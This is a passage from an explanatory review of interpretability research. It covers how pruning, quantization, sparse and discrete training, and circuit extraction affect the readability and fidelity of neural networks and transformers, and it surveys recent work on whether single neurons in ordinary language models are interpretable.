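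In each round of pruning, the researchers removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. Accuracy and the number of interpretable units held steady until only 16.8% of the weights were left, then both declined gradually. Pruning did not make the network more interpretable, which counts against the idea that unnecessary weights merely hide a simple solution.

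The number of interpretable units stayed steady, but many of the individual units changed. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still responded to the same concept, so roughly 56% kept their original meaning. Some of the others may have changed only because the network was retrained from an early point. Retraining the unpruned network from that point and counting the changes would test this, but Frankle and Bau don't report that comparison.

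Pruning can also create concepts. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) reset the weights to their random starting values after pruning and found units that already responded to simple concepts such as colors. Choosing which weights to delete seems to have some of the same effects as training, so a concept in a pruned network does not necessarily come from the dense network's trained weights.

The reassuring part of Frankle and Bau's result has a counterpart in language models. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) studied quantization, which rounds a network's weights to fewer bits (eight bits allow 256 values, and four allow 16). Accuracy usually fell by 1% to 4%, although one model lost 17% on film reviews. The share of units that were never active barely changed. In the first layer of one model, it was 23.35% before quantization and 23.43% after rounding to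 four bits.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) shows how much such totals can leave out. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. Duan used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. He kept the autoencoder fixed, rounded the weights of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and correlated each feature's activations before and after rounding on the same text. He counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

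| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At seven bits, the model's predictions improved, but almost a fifth of the features fell below the threshold. The improvement was probably an accident of rounding, since eight bits made the predictions slightly worse. At six bits, almost half of the features fell below the threshold, but none had a correlation below 0.5, so they were degraded rather than lost. At four bits, more than half had correlations below 0.5. This fits the distinction in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) between quantized models whose computations survive with less precision and those in which essential parts stop working.

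Pruning can also leave a component in place but reverse what it does. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2, a transformer, without retraining it. Transformers have parts called attention heads that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Earlier research had identified 26 heads that help GPT-2 end a sentence with the right name. For example, if Mary and John are out shopping and John hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. After Faumi and Sumanathilaka deleted 30% of the hidden units outside the heads, all 26 heads were still in place, but the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, down from 94.8%. One head that normally copies the right name now gave it 5% of its attention and the wrong name 65%.

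This model had a better (lower) perplexity than one with 30% of its heads removed at random (74.6 against 140.1), but it got fewer names right. Both perplexities were far above the original's 11.5. The cause is uncertain because the paper describes the deleted units as the smallest in one place and the largest in another.

### Similar accuracy, different answers

The best-known comparison of answers is Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks on ImageNet without pruning and 30 more for each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. For every test image they took the most common answer in each group, and counted the images on which the pruned group's answer differed from the unpruned group's. They did the same with quantized networks. In the table, the counts are converted to shares of the 50,000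 test images:

| Networks | Average accuracy | Images with a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 3.6% |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 4.4% |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 6.1% |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 10.3% |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 4.0% |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 4.2% |

The affected images were difficult even for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also found that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others.

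This resembles the exception in Mozer and Smolensky's experiment, which a pruned network would have lost first. But the table doesn't show how much two groups of 30 separately trained networks would differ without any pruning. They would probably differ on a few percent of images. Rounding to 16 bits hardly changes a network's calculations, yet it appears to alter 4.0% of the answers, more than the 3.6% for removing 30% of the weights. The rise to 10.3% is therefore much better evidence of an effect than the 3.6%.

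Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning, but they base this on comparing 8-bit networks with networks that had lost 90% of their weights. The difference disappears at equal accuracy (76.46%), where the 30%-pruned networks gave a different answer from the originals on slightly fewer images than the 8-bit networks did. Similarly, when Duan pruned language models to about the same perplexity as their 6-bit versions, the two methods damaged largely the same features.

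Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, repeated the experiment with text, using two kinds of network, eight pruning methods and again 30 networks per group. They confirmed that pruning does far more harm on some cases than average accuracy shows. In their data, these were mostly longer and more complex texts. Pruning affected BERT, a transformer, more than an older recurrent network. When BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the gentlest method changed its usual answer on 3% of cases with 20% of the weights removed, 8% with 70% removed and 28% with 99% removed.

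Their figures also separate the effect of deleting weights from that of further training. On film reviews, removing 20% of the recurrent network's weights changed its answer on 2% of cases under every method that trained the pruned network from its starting weights, and on 5% under every method that continued training from the current weights. With one of the latter methods, the figure stayed at 5% up to 99% pruning. Most of that disagreement apparently came from the additional training rather than the missing weights, so NeuroRule's loop of pruning and retraining might also change a network's answers.

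Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that rare features survive pruning best. They pruned 30% of a small Llama model without retraining, which raised its perplexity only from 17.7 to 20.9. Of the rarest fifth of its features, 95.7% had a match in the pruned model, compared with 56.5% of the most frequent fifth. This need not contradict Hooker and colleagues, because a difficult image may depend on fine distinctions between common features rather than on rare ones. The matching may also be unreliable, because Borobia and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each model, and two autoencoders trained on the same model from different starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features.

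A simplified network may give the same answers as the original for different reasons. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) compared maps of which parts of an image mattered to a network's answer before and after rounding to four bits. With one method of making the maps, the correlation was 0.98 for one network, 0.56 for another and 0.28 for a third. A different method gave 0.75 for the third network, so the size of the change depends partly on how the maps are made.

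### Simplified copies on unfamiliar data

Retraining complicates most of these comparisons. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) avoided retraining by simplifying one part of a trained transformer and leaving the rest unchanged. In their first task, the network had to predict the type of each closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, such as ([])[], with 20 bracket types. It was trained on strings nested up to ten deep.

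To find the matching opening bracket, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and compares it with a similar list, a key, for each earlier position. The closer the match, the more attention that position receives. Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries of the second layer in three ways:

- They grouped them into clusters and replaced each with the center of its cluster, much as NeuroRule did with hidden activations.
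- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- They left them unchanged but gave all the attention to the single best match.

The copy with four directions gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the four-direction copy often disagreed with it, and the clustered copy also matched it less well. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time, and a copy with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

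The simplified keys and queries captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. That is often enough for familiar strings, but the original network also relied on finer differences when the strings were new, so someone who studied only the simplified copy would have underestimated the original.

Giving all the attention to the best match had the opposite effect. The resulting copy was faithful to the original on new patterns but slightly more accurate on deeper strings, because it removed the unhelpful attention that the original gave to other brackets. The finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks in the 1990s were also more accurate than their networks on long strings.

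A second experiment used larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java programs. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same, counting only cases that the original got right. Agreement was consistently lower on programs in other languages than on Java programs. It was lowest when they simplified a head that helped to repeat names from earlier in the program. Agreement on repeated words then fell to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement did not visibly fall on Java programs with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

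These results show that no fidelity figure is guaranteed to hold for inputs unlike those used to measure it. The rules for Function 2 agreed with NeuroRule's pruned network on all the test cases but failed on a person unlike any in the data. Friedman and colleagues found the same weakness systematically in unpruned networks.

### When the rest of the network compensates

A pruning loop deletes a connection if the network does nearly as well without it. It is tempting to conclude that the network had not been using that connection. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested this inference on the Mary and John task. They switched off heads that normally favor the right name and measured how much the network's preference for that name fell. If nothing else changed, the fall would equal the heads' own contribution. Any shortfall is compensation by the rest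 of the network:

fall in preference = contribution removed − compensation

In a model with 410 million weights, removing a contribution of 0.5 triggered a compensation of about 0.55, so the preference for the right name became slightly stronger. Some heads that normally suppress the answer did so less, and others contributed more. A model with 12 billion weights lost 0.38 of the 0.5. Rounding the heads' weights to four bits had a similar effect, with 55% of the damage reaching the output in the small model and 91% in the large one.

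Judged by its output, the small model didn't need those heads, even though they had contributed to its answers. A pruning loop would delete them, and the remaining network would compute the answer another way, without retraining.

Pruning can still give reproducible results. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) pruned Llama models down to the parts needed for a single task. The small remainder agreed closely with the full model, and five runs with different random starts kept largely the same attention heads. This addresses the worry that pruning results depend on chance, but not the objection from Gupta and colleagues, because the same method could reliably keep one working mechanism and delete others that the full model also uses.

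### Which stages the experiments compared

In most of these experiments, the first two stages in the sequence from ordinary network to rule set are the same network. Researchers who used weight decay did so for accuracy, not to make the network readable, so the dense network was also the ordinary one. Quantization is not a stage in the sequence, because it rounds weights but leaves activations continuous.

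| Experiment | Stages compared | Was the second made from the first? |
|---|---|---|
| Zilke and colleagues, trained networks | Ordinary network and rule set | Yes |
| González and colleagues | Ordinary and pruned networks, through a rule set for each | Yes, with long retraining |
| Frankle and Bau | Ordinary and pruned networks | Yes, but retrained from an early point |
| Hooker and colleagues, Tropeano and colleagues | Ordinary and pruned networks | No, they compared separately trained groups |
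| Faumi and Sumanathilaka, Borobia and colleagues | Ordinary network and pruned network before retraining | Yes |
| Friedman and colleagues | Ordinary network and a version with simplified keys, queries or attention, closest to the discretized stage | Yes, without pruning or retraining |

Zilke and colleagues' parity network falls outside the sequence because nobody trained it. Duan compared an ordinary network with both quantized and pruned copies. Gupta and colleagues compared an ordinary network with copies in which they had damaged selected heads. None of these experiments took a single network through all five stages.

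## Sparse and discrete transformers trained to be readable

A transformer predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). It alternates between attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text, and layers of hidden units, which work on one position at a time. A circuit is a small set of units and connections in a transformer that together carry out one task.

Most of the experiments in the previous section simplified networks that researchers had trained only to perform well. Since 2023, other researchers have returned to the older idea of training a network so that people can read it. The operations of the 1990s have close counterparts in this work:

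| | Small networks of the 1990s | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting weights | A penalty, or a few permitted values | A limit on how many weights may differ from zero |
| Pruning | Remove connections for good, then retrain | Switch off whatever one task doesn't need, and leave the weights alone |
| Discretizing activations | Round each hidden unit to a few levels | Round whole groups of activations, or force each part to make a definite choice |
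| Product | If-then rules | A circuit or a computer program |

The resemblance ends at the last row. A small language model with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens that takes up to 256 of them at a time can receive about 10⁸⁴⁸ different inputs, so a list of rules from inputs to answers would not be of much use. Researchers instead stop at something like NeuroRule's intermediate rules, which describe what each hidden unit does.

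### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They did this to discourage superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has hidden units by spreading each concept over many units. Between layers, a transformer keeps its activations in a running list of numbers called channels. With so few nonzero weights, each hidden unit can read and write only a few channels, which makes it hard for the unit to take part in many concepts.

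Each training step adjusts all the weights as usual and then sets all but the largest in each group, by absolute value, to zero. If the limit is two weights per group and the adjustment produces 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, the result is 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The limit falls gradually over the first half of training. A weight at zero can return if a later adjustment makes it larger than one of the weights in use.

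NeuroRule removed connections from a network that had already learned its task. Gao and colleagues' method is closer to Blassig's GDS, because the restriction shapes what the network learns. Mozer and Smolensky's warning that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance still applies, but here the rest of the network can adapt to a bad choice during training. The method doesn't produce a trained dense network, so the sparse one can only be compared with a separately trained model.

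### Finding the circuit for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which one opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they attached a gate to every hidden unit, every attention channel, and every point where a layer reads or writes a channel. Closing a gate freezes that part at its average activation. They then trained the gates, with the model's weights fixed, to minimize

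error on the task + c × number of open gates

where c sets the price of each additional part.

Mozer and Smolensky had only imagined such gates, as a way to estimate relevance. Gao and colleagues trained theirs using the slope of a smooth curve, as Zeng, Goodman and Smyth had done with hard thresholds. Gao's group looked for the smallest circuit with an error of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

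The circuit for closing strings works as follows:

1. In the first layer, two hidden units respond to the opening quotation mark. One is a detector, positive for either kind of mark. The other is a classifier, positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head looks for positions where the detector is positive, and so attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the classifier's value from that position to the current one. A positive value leads the model to write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

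Suppose, for example, that there are 20 tokens so far, with a match score of 6 at the opening mark and 0 everywhere else. The mark receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19), or 95.5%, of the attention. If the classifier's value is 1 or −1, the head outputs 0.955 or −0.955, so the two cases are easy to distinguish.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes (the parts that can have a gate) and nine connections. It is informative because it shows how this model ends a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. Reducing the circuit to an if-then rule would leave only the requirement that the marks match, which any model that can write Python meets.

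The description is also a simplification. For example, it treats what the head looks for as constant, although this varies slightly. When Gao and colleagues made it exactly constant, the model's error on all kinds of code, not just on this task, rose 18% as much as when they removed that part of the head. Only nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the model belong to the circuit, so some of these components may also do other jobs.

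### A circuit that predicted mistakes

Another task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. In the circuit for this task, a detector marks every opening bracket, an attention head averages the detector's output over all tokens so far, and a second head tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count. If the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would classify a long nested list as flat, and that a stray opening bracket in a comment would make it classify a flat list as nested. Both predictions held for the complete model, not just the pruned circuit.

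The long-list trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, so the prediction held for networks that had not been simplified, whereas NeuroRule's rules had predicted a mistake by the pruned network they came from. This suggests that ordinary models also estimate depth from some kind of average, though a different mechanism could fail on long lists too.

The short description of this circuit took manual work. Gao and colleagues left out 59 components that seemed to repeat or amplify what the others did, and rescaled two activations to compensate. They chose three circuits that looked simple to study by hand, and spent about a day on each.

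They also tried discretizing activations, allowing each one in a circuit only two values. This often worked, and worked better in larger models, but models with fewer nonzero weights were generally harder to discretize. One unit in the bracket task had three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, much like the generation unit in Hinton's family-tree network. Removing connections and separating activations are both meant to make a network readable, but each can make the other harder, as González and colleagues had also found.

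### Smaller circuits at a high price

Gao and colleagues also ran the pruning method on ordinary networks, which they call dense models. The circuits in a sparse model had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. One reason is that graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the circuits built for this. On Nvidia's H100, those circuits can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, so they don't expect sparse models to reach the level of the best language models.

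If the total number of weights stays the same, having fewer nonzero weights makes predictions worse but circuits smaller. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves predictions and shrinks circuits. Gao and colleagues did not manage to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they trained them on Python code written by other language models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

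Tokens that were hard for sparse models to predict were usually hard for ordinary models too, and the correlation was about as high as between two ordinary models with different random starts. Comparing two ordinary models gives the right baseline because, as Ripley and Ripley observed, ordinary networks disagree with one another, but few studies of shaping have used it. The correlation doesn't necessarily mean that sparse and ordinary models learn similar mechanisms, because the end of a common phrase is easy for any model to predict and an arbitrary variable name is hard.

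### Do the circuits describe the sparse model?

A circuit might fail to describe even the sparse model it comes from, so Gao and colleagues tested theirs in two ways. The model could still perform the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, but its performance dropped severely when they removed only the circuit.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 post from a fellowship program at Anthropic, reproduces their main results but disputes this point, presenting evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations.

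The pruning objective allows such a mismatch because it rewards correct answers, not agreement with the complete model. Suppose one part of a model adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 2. The complete model favors the right answer by 1. Closing the second part's gate raises this to 3 and also makes the circuit smaller, so the search will close it. The circuit then performs better than the model but leaves out something the model does. This is an example, within a single network, of the conflict between accuracy and fidelity that Zhou described.

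Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its average, is weaker than causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing requires a circuit to keep working when each of those activations is replaced with any value it takes on other text, and when activations the circuit treats as equivalent are swapped for each other. In early experiments, the team found the first requirement much harder to meet than their own test, and they met the second for only some tasks.

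Other researchers have looked for meaning in single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) covers one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and an existing ordinary model, Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes connections readable. It also suggests that the training created the readable connections rather than uncovering them, since many weights in the ordinary models had no such explanation.

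### Bridges to an existing model

The models described so far are new and used only for research. Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with a series of bridges, one before each layer of attention heads and each layer of hidden units. Each bridge converts the ordinary model's activations at that point into the sparse model's, and back.

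Besides the usual prediction error, training minimized three quantities:

- the difference between each model's actual activations and those that the bridge calculates from the other model;
- the change in the ordinary model's predictions when a calculation starts in the ordinary model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the sparse one;
- the same change when it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the ordinary one.

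Bridges address the question, left open by NeuroRule, of how well a simplified network agrees with the dense one. They make this agreement part of the training goal, at every layer as well as in the final answer. Two networks that reach the same answers by different steps would do badly if a calculation had to switch from one to the other halfway.

Training still covered only the mixtures that switch between the two networks once. A model with four layers of each kind has eight places to switch, and so 256 possible mixtures.

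Gao and colleagues reported two tests on an ordinary four-layer model. In the first, they gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's classifier channel as if the mark were single, converted that change through a bridge, and added it to the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. In the second, they used a channel that distinguishes "while True", which needs a colon, from "return True", which needs a new line. The same procedure made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

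These preliminary results are evidence that the ordinary model stores the type of quotation mark somewhere the bridge can reach, and that it uses this information. They don't show that the ordinary model finds the mark with a detector and copies its type with one head, as the sparse circuit does. The researchers also chose both channels by hand and trained the sparse model to match this ordinary model, so some of the correspondence comes from that training. A more demanding test would change each step of the circuit in turn and check whether the ordinary model responded as expected from the circuit.

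Sparse training still takes a lot of computation, even with bridges. To reduce it, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as those in which a model might deceive someone. One of the method's developers later wrote, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that having to train a new model is a downside they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean.

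### Making an existing model sparse

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes an approach that takes less compute. It continues training an existing model so that each position attends to only a few others, while the model's performance stays about the same. Researchers can then compare the model's circuits for the same tasks before and after this training.

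In GPT-2, the two sets of circuits overlapped by only about 40% to 50%. A separate comparison of attention patterns found that the match between the sparse heads and the original ones was limited, but reliably better than chance. The researchers wanted to reorganize the model's computation into simpler paths, and state that they did not aim to preserve the original circuits.

This is unusually direct evidence of what shaping does, because it comes from circuits rather than accuracy. Sparse training kept part of the original mechanism and replaced much of the rest, even though it began from the trained model and barely affected performance. As in Tropeano and colleagues' experiments, some of the difference may come from the further training rather than from sparsity.

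### Discrete codes and transformer programs

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) discretized trained transformers by inserting a codebook, a fixed collection of learned activation patterns, at each layer. The network was then trained further, with each layer's activations replaced by the sum of the few closest patterns. A codebook rounds many hidden units together, whereas NeuroRule had rounded each one separately.

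The method starts from an existing model and modestly reduces its performance. In a test on sequences from a finite-state machine with far more states than the network had hidden units, individual codes came to represent individual states, and switching on a state's code made the network behave as if the machine were in that state. Das and Mozer's DOLCE pursued a similar goal with recurrent networks in 1994. But a codebook makes only the activations discrete, and an ordinary network still computes each layer's codes from those in the layer before.

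Friedman, Wettig and Chen, in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), made the calculation discrete as well. They trained new transformers under constraints strict enough for a computer to translate each one directly into a program. Each attention head had to select which variables to read and a single position to copy from, and it stored the result as a new variable instead of mixing it into the old ones. On small problems such as sorting, these models performed about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size. The translation is exact, so the program is perfectly faithful to the constrained model, as with Łukasiewicz neural networks, but the method does not involve an ordinary model at any stage.

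### From a discrete transformer to Python

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended this design to ordinary numbers. Its Discrete Transformer is also trained from scratch. It keeps a list of variables, each a single number, and every part of the network adds new variables to the list. Attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another. Small groups of hidden units do the arithmetic, usually on two variables at a time.

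Training has to settle which variables each part reads. At first, a part reads a weighted mixture of all the variables, and a quantity called temperature, τ, controls how even the mixture is. A variable with score s receives a weight proportional to e^(s/τ). For three variables with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and ignoring the random noise that training adds, the weights are:

| Temperature | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
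|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training, so the network could adjust its weights smoothly at the start and its choices were definite by the end. They found that it usually learned the task before its choices became final.

They then converted the trained network into Python. They tested whether each attention head always copied from a fixed distance back, or always copied the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. For each group of hidden units, they recorded inputs and outputs and used a program to search for a formula that fitted them. This step is pedagogical extraction applied to one small part at a time, like Setiono's hidden-unit splitting, and it works because each part has few inputs.

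One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits was 1. If a is the current bit and b the previous one, the extracted program amounts to:

v = 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17a + 0.17b

For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the program outputs approximately 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 and −0.01, which round to the right answers. Multiplying out the program gives very nearly a + b − 2ab. This formula is easier to check than the program, but it is less faithful to the network because, unlike the program, it doesn't show that two attention heads fetch the same bit.

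The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, accuracy was 99% for binary addition, 98% for balanced parentheses, 67% for division by three and 2% for a physics problem about magnetic forces. An earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks was fully accurate on 21 of the 24, but it could not be applied to five tasks with continuous values that the Discrete Transformer could handle.

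The main drawback of these models is that they are less general. Each part reads so few numbers that a task combining information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models on simple tasks, and left out tasks whose rule the search program could not express.

Two of their experiments show that the constraints influence which solution the network finds. A model that had to output the larger of the last two numbers normally did so by arithmetic. When Zhang and colleagues took away the hidden units, it learned to copy the larger number with an attention head. In another task, a model predicted the motion of a spring from its last two positions:

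yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ

When they hid those two positions, the model found a different formula that always gives the same result:

yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁

Substituting the first formula for yₜ₋₁ into itself produces the second. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a scientist can steer the model towards a useful form. It also means a perfectly accurate program from a constrained transformer does not show which of the possible methods an ordinary transformer would use.

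### Perhaps ordinary networks are already readable

Sparse and discrete training are both based on the assumption that ordinary networks are too tangled to read directly. The main evidence was that many hidden units seemed to be polysemantic, responding to unrelated concepts. One unit in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a standard for a unit that represents a single concept. A unit represents "blue" if it is strongly active for the word, stays close to zero otherwise, and pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes it.

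In 2026, several groups argued that ordinary language models come closer to this standard than researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of hidden units (called neurons in this literature) can be as sparse as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, separate networks that imitate a layer of hidden units using a few active features at a time. It found that many transcoder features follow a single hidden unit almost exactly. Most of the other features differed between training runs, although many of them represented additional concepts that people could recognize.

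*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) made the strongest claim. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each hidden unit's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of hidden units interpretable, by its most generous measure.

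Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion to growth during training. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the unit mixed unrelated things.

The essay also describes an experiment with InceptionV1, an image network whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata trained it with improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. The size of the network and the training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. The improvements made the network more readable as well as better, but nobody introduced them for readability, so it is still an ordinary network by the definition used for the 1990s systems.

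Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on judgments about how many weak activations to count and what to consider a single job. Counting positive and negative activations separately also raises the figure, because a unit that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative is counted as two clean halves.

### How many units does one prediction need?

In the companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide firmer measurements of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its expert layers contain blocks of hidden units, called experts, that the model uses only for some tokens. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the hidden activations in these layers to zero raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each unit they studied. With the description, another model could distinguish text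 that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a unit's strong activations with ones predicted from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the unit.

This is close to a fidelity test for single units, and no 1990s method had an equivalent for an unpruned network of this size. However, more than a quarter of the recoverable damage remained, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some units really are polysemantic.

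Even if every unit is readable, a prediction can involve too many of them. A reply to Goodfire's work by inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports how many hidden units 23 open models need for each token if their error may rise by no more than 2.9%. These are the results for the models without experts:

| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Units needed per token |
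|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their units for a single prediction, but the number of units they need still rises. At one sentence per unit, explaining a single prediction by the largest Gemma model would take 286,000 sentences. Thrun had the same problem of length with 10,000 correct rules for a robot arm. A circuit for one narrow task can be much smaller, because most of the units needed for a prediction contribute to other aspects of it.

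### What a unit adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, examined what hidden units contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One unit in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit therefore has a single function in the output, even though its inputs cover two unrelated subjects.

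In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out a unit contributing one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another. Moving a unit's output to most other layers left its meaning roughly unchanged.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, although most of those units represent concepts related to the fact. Understanding the individual units can therefore still leave someone without a short account of how the model recalls the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they tested whether single units are useful in practice. The units detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

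These findings weaken the case for shaping hidden units, but they are less relevant to the connections between them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained transformer compresses many concepts into the channels that carry information between layers, but not into the hidden units. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, when many readable units communicate through a limited number of channels, large weights can link units that never affect each other on real text. Someone tracing the model's connections can't easily tell those links from the ones that matter. Sparse training prevents most such links from forming, but it is still unclear how reliably anyone can identify them in an existing model.
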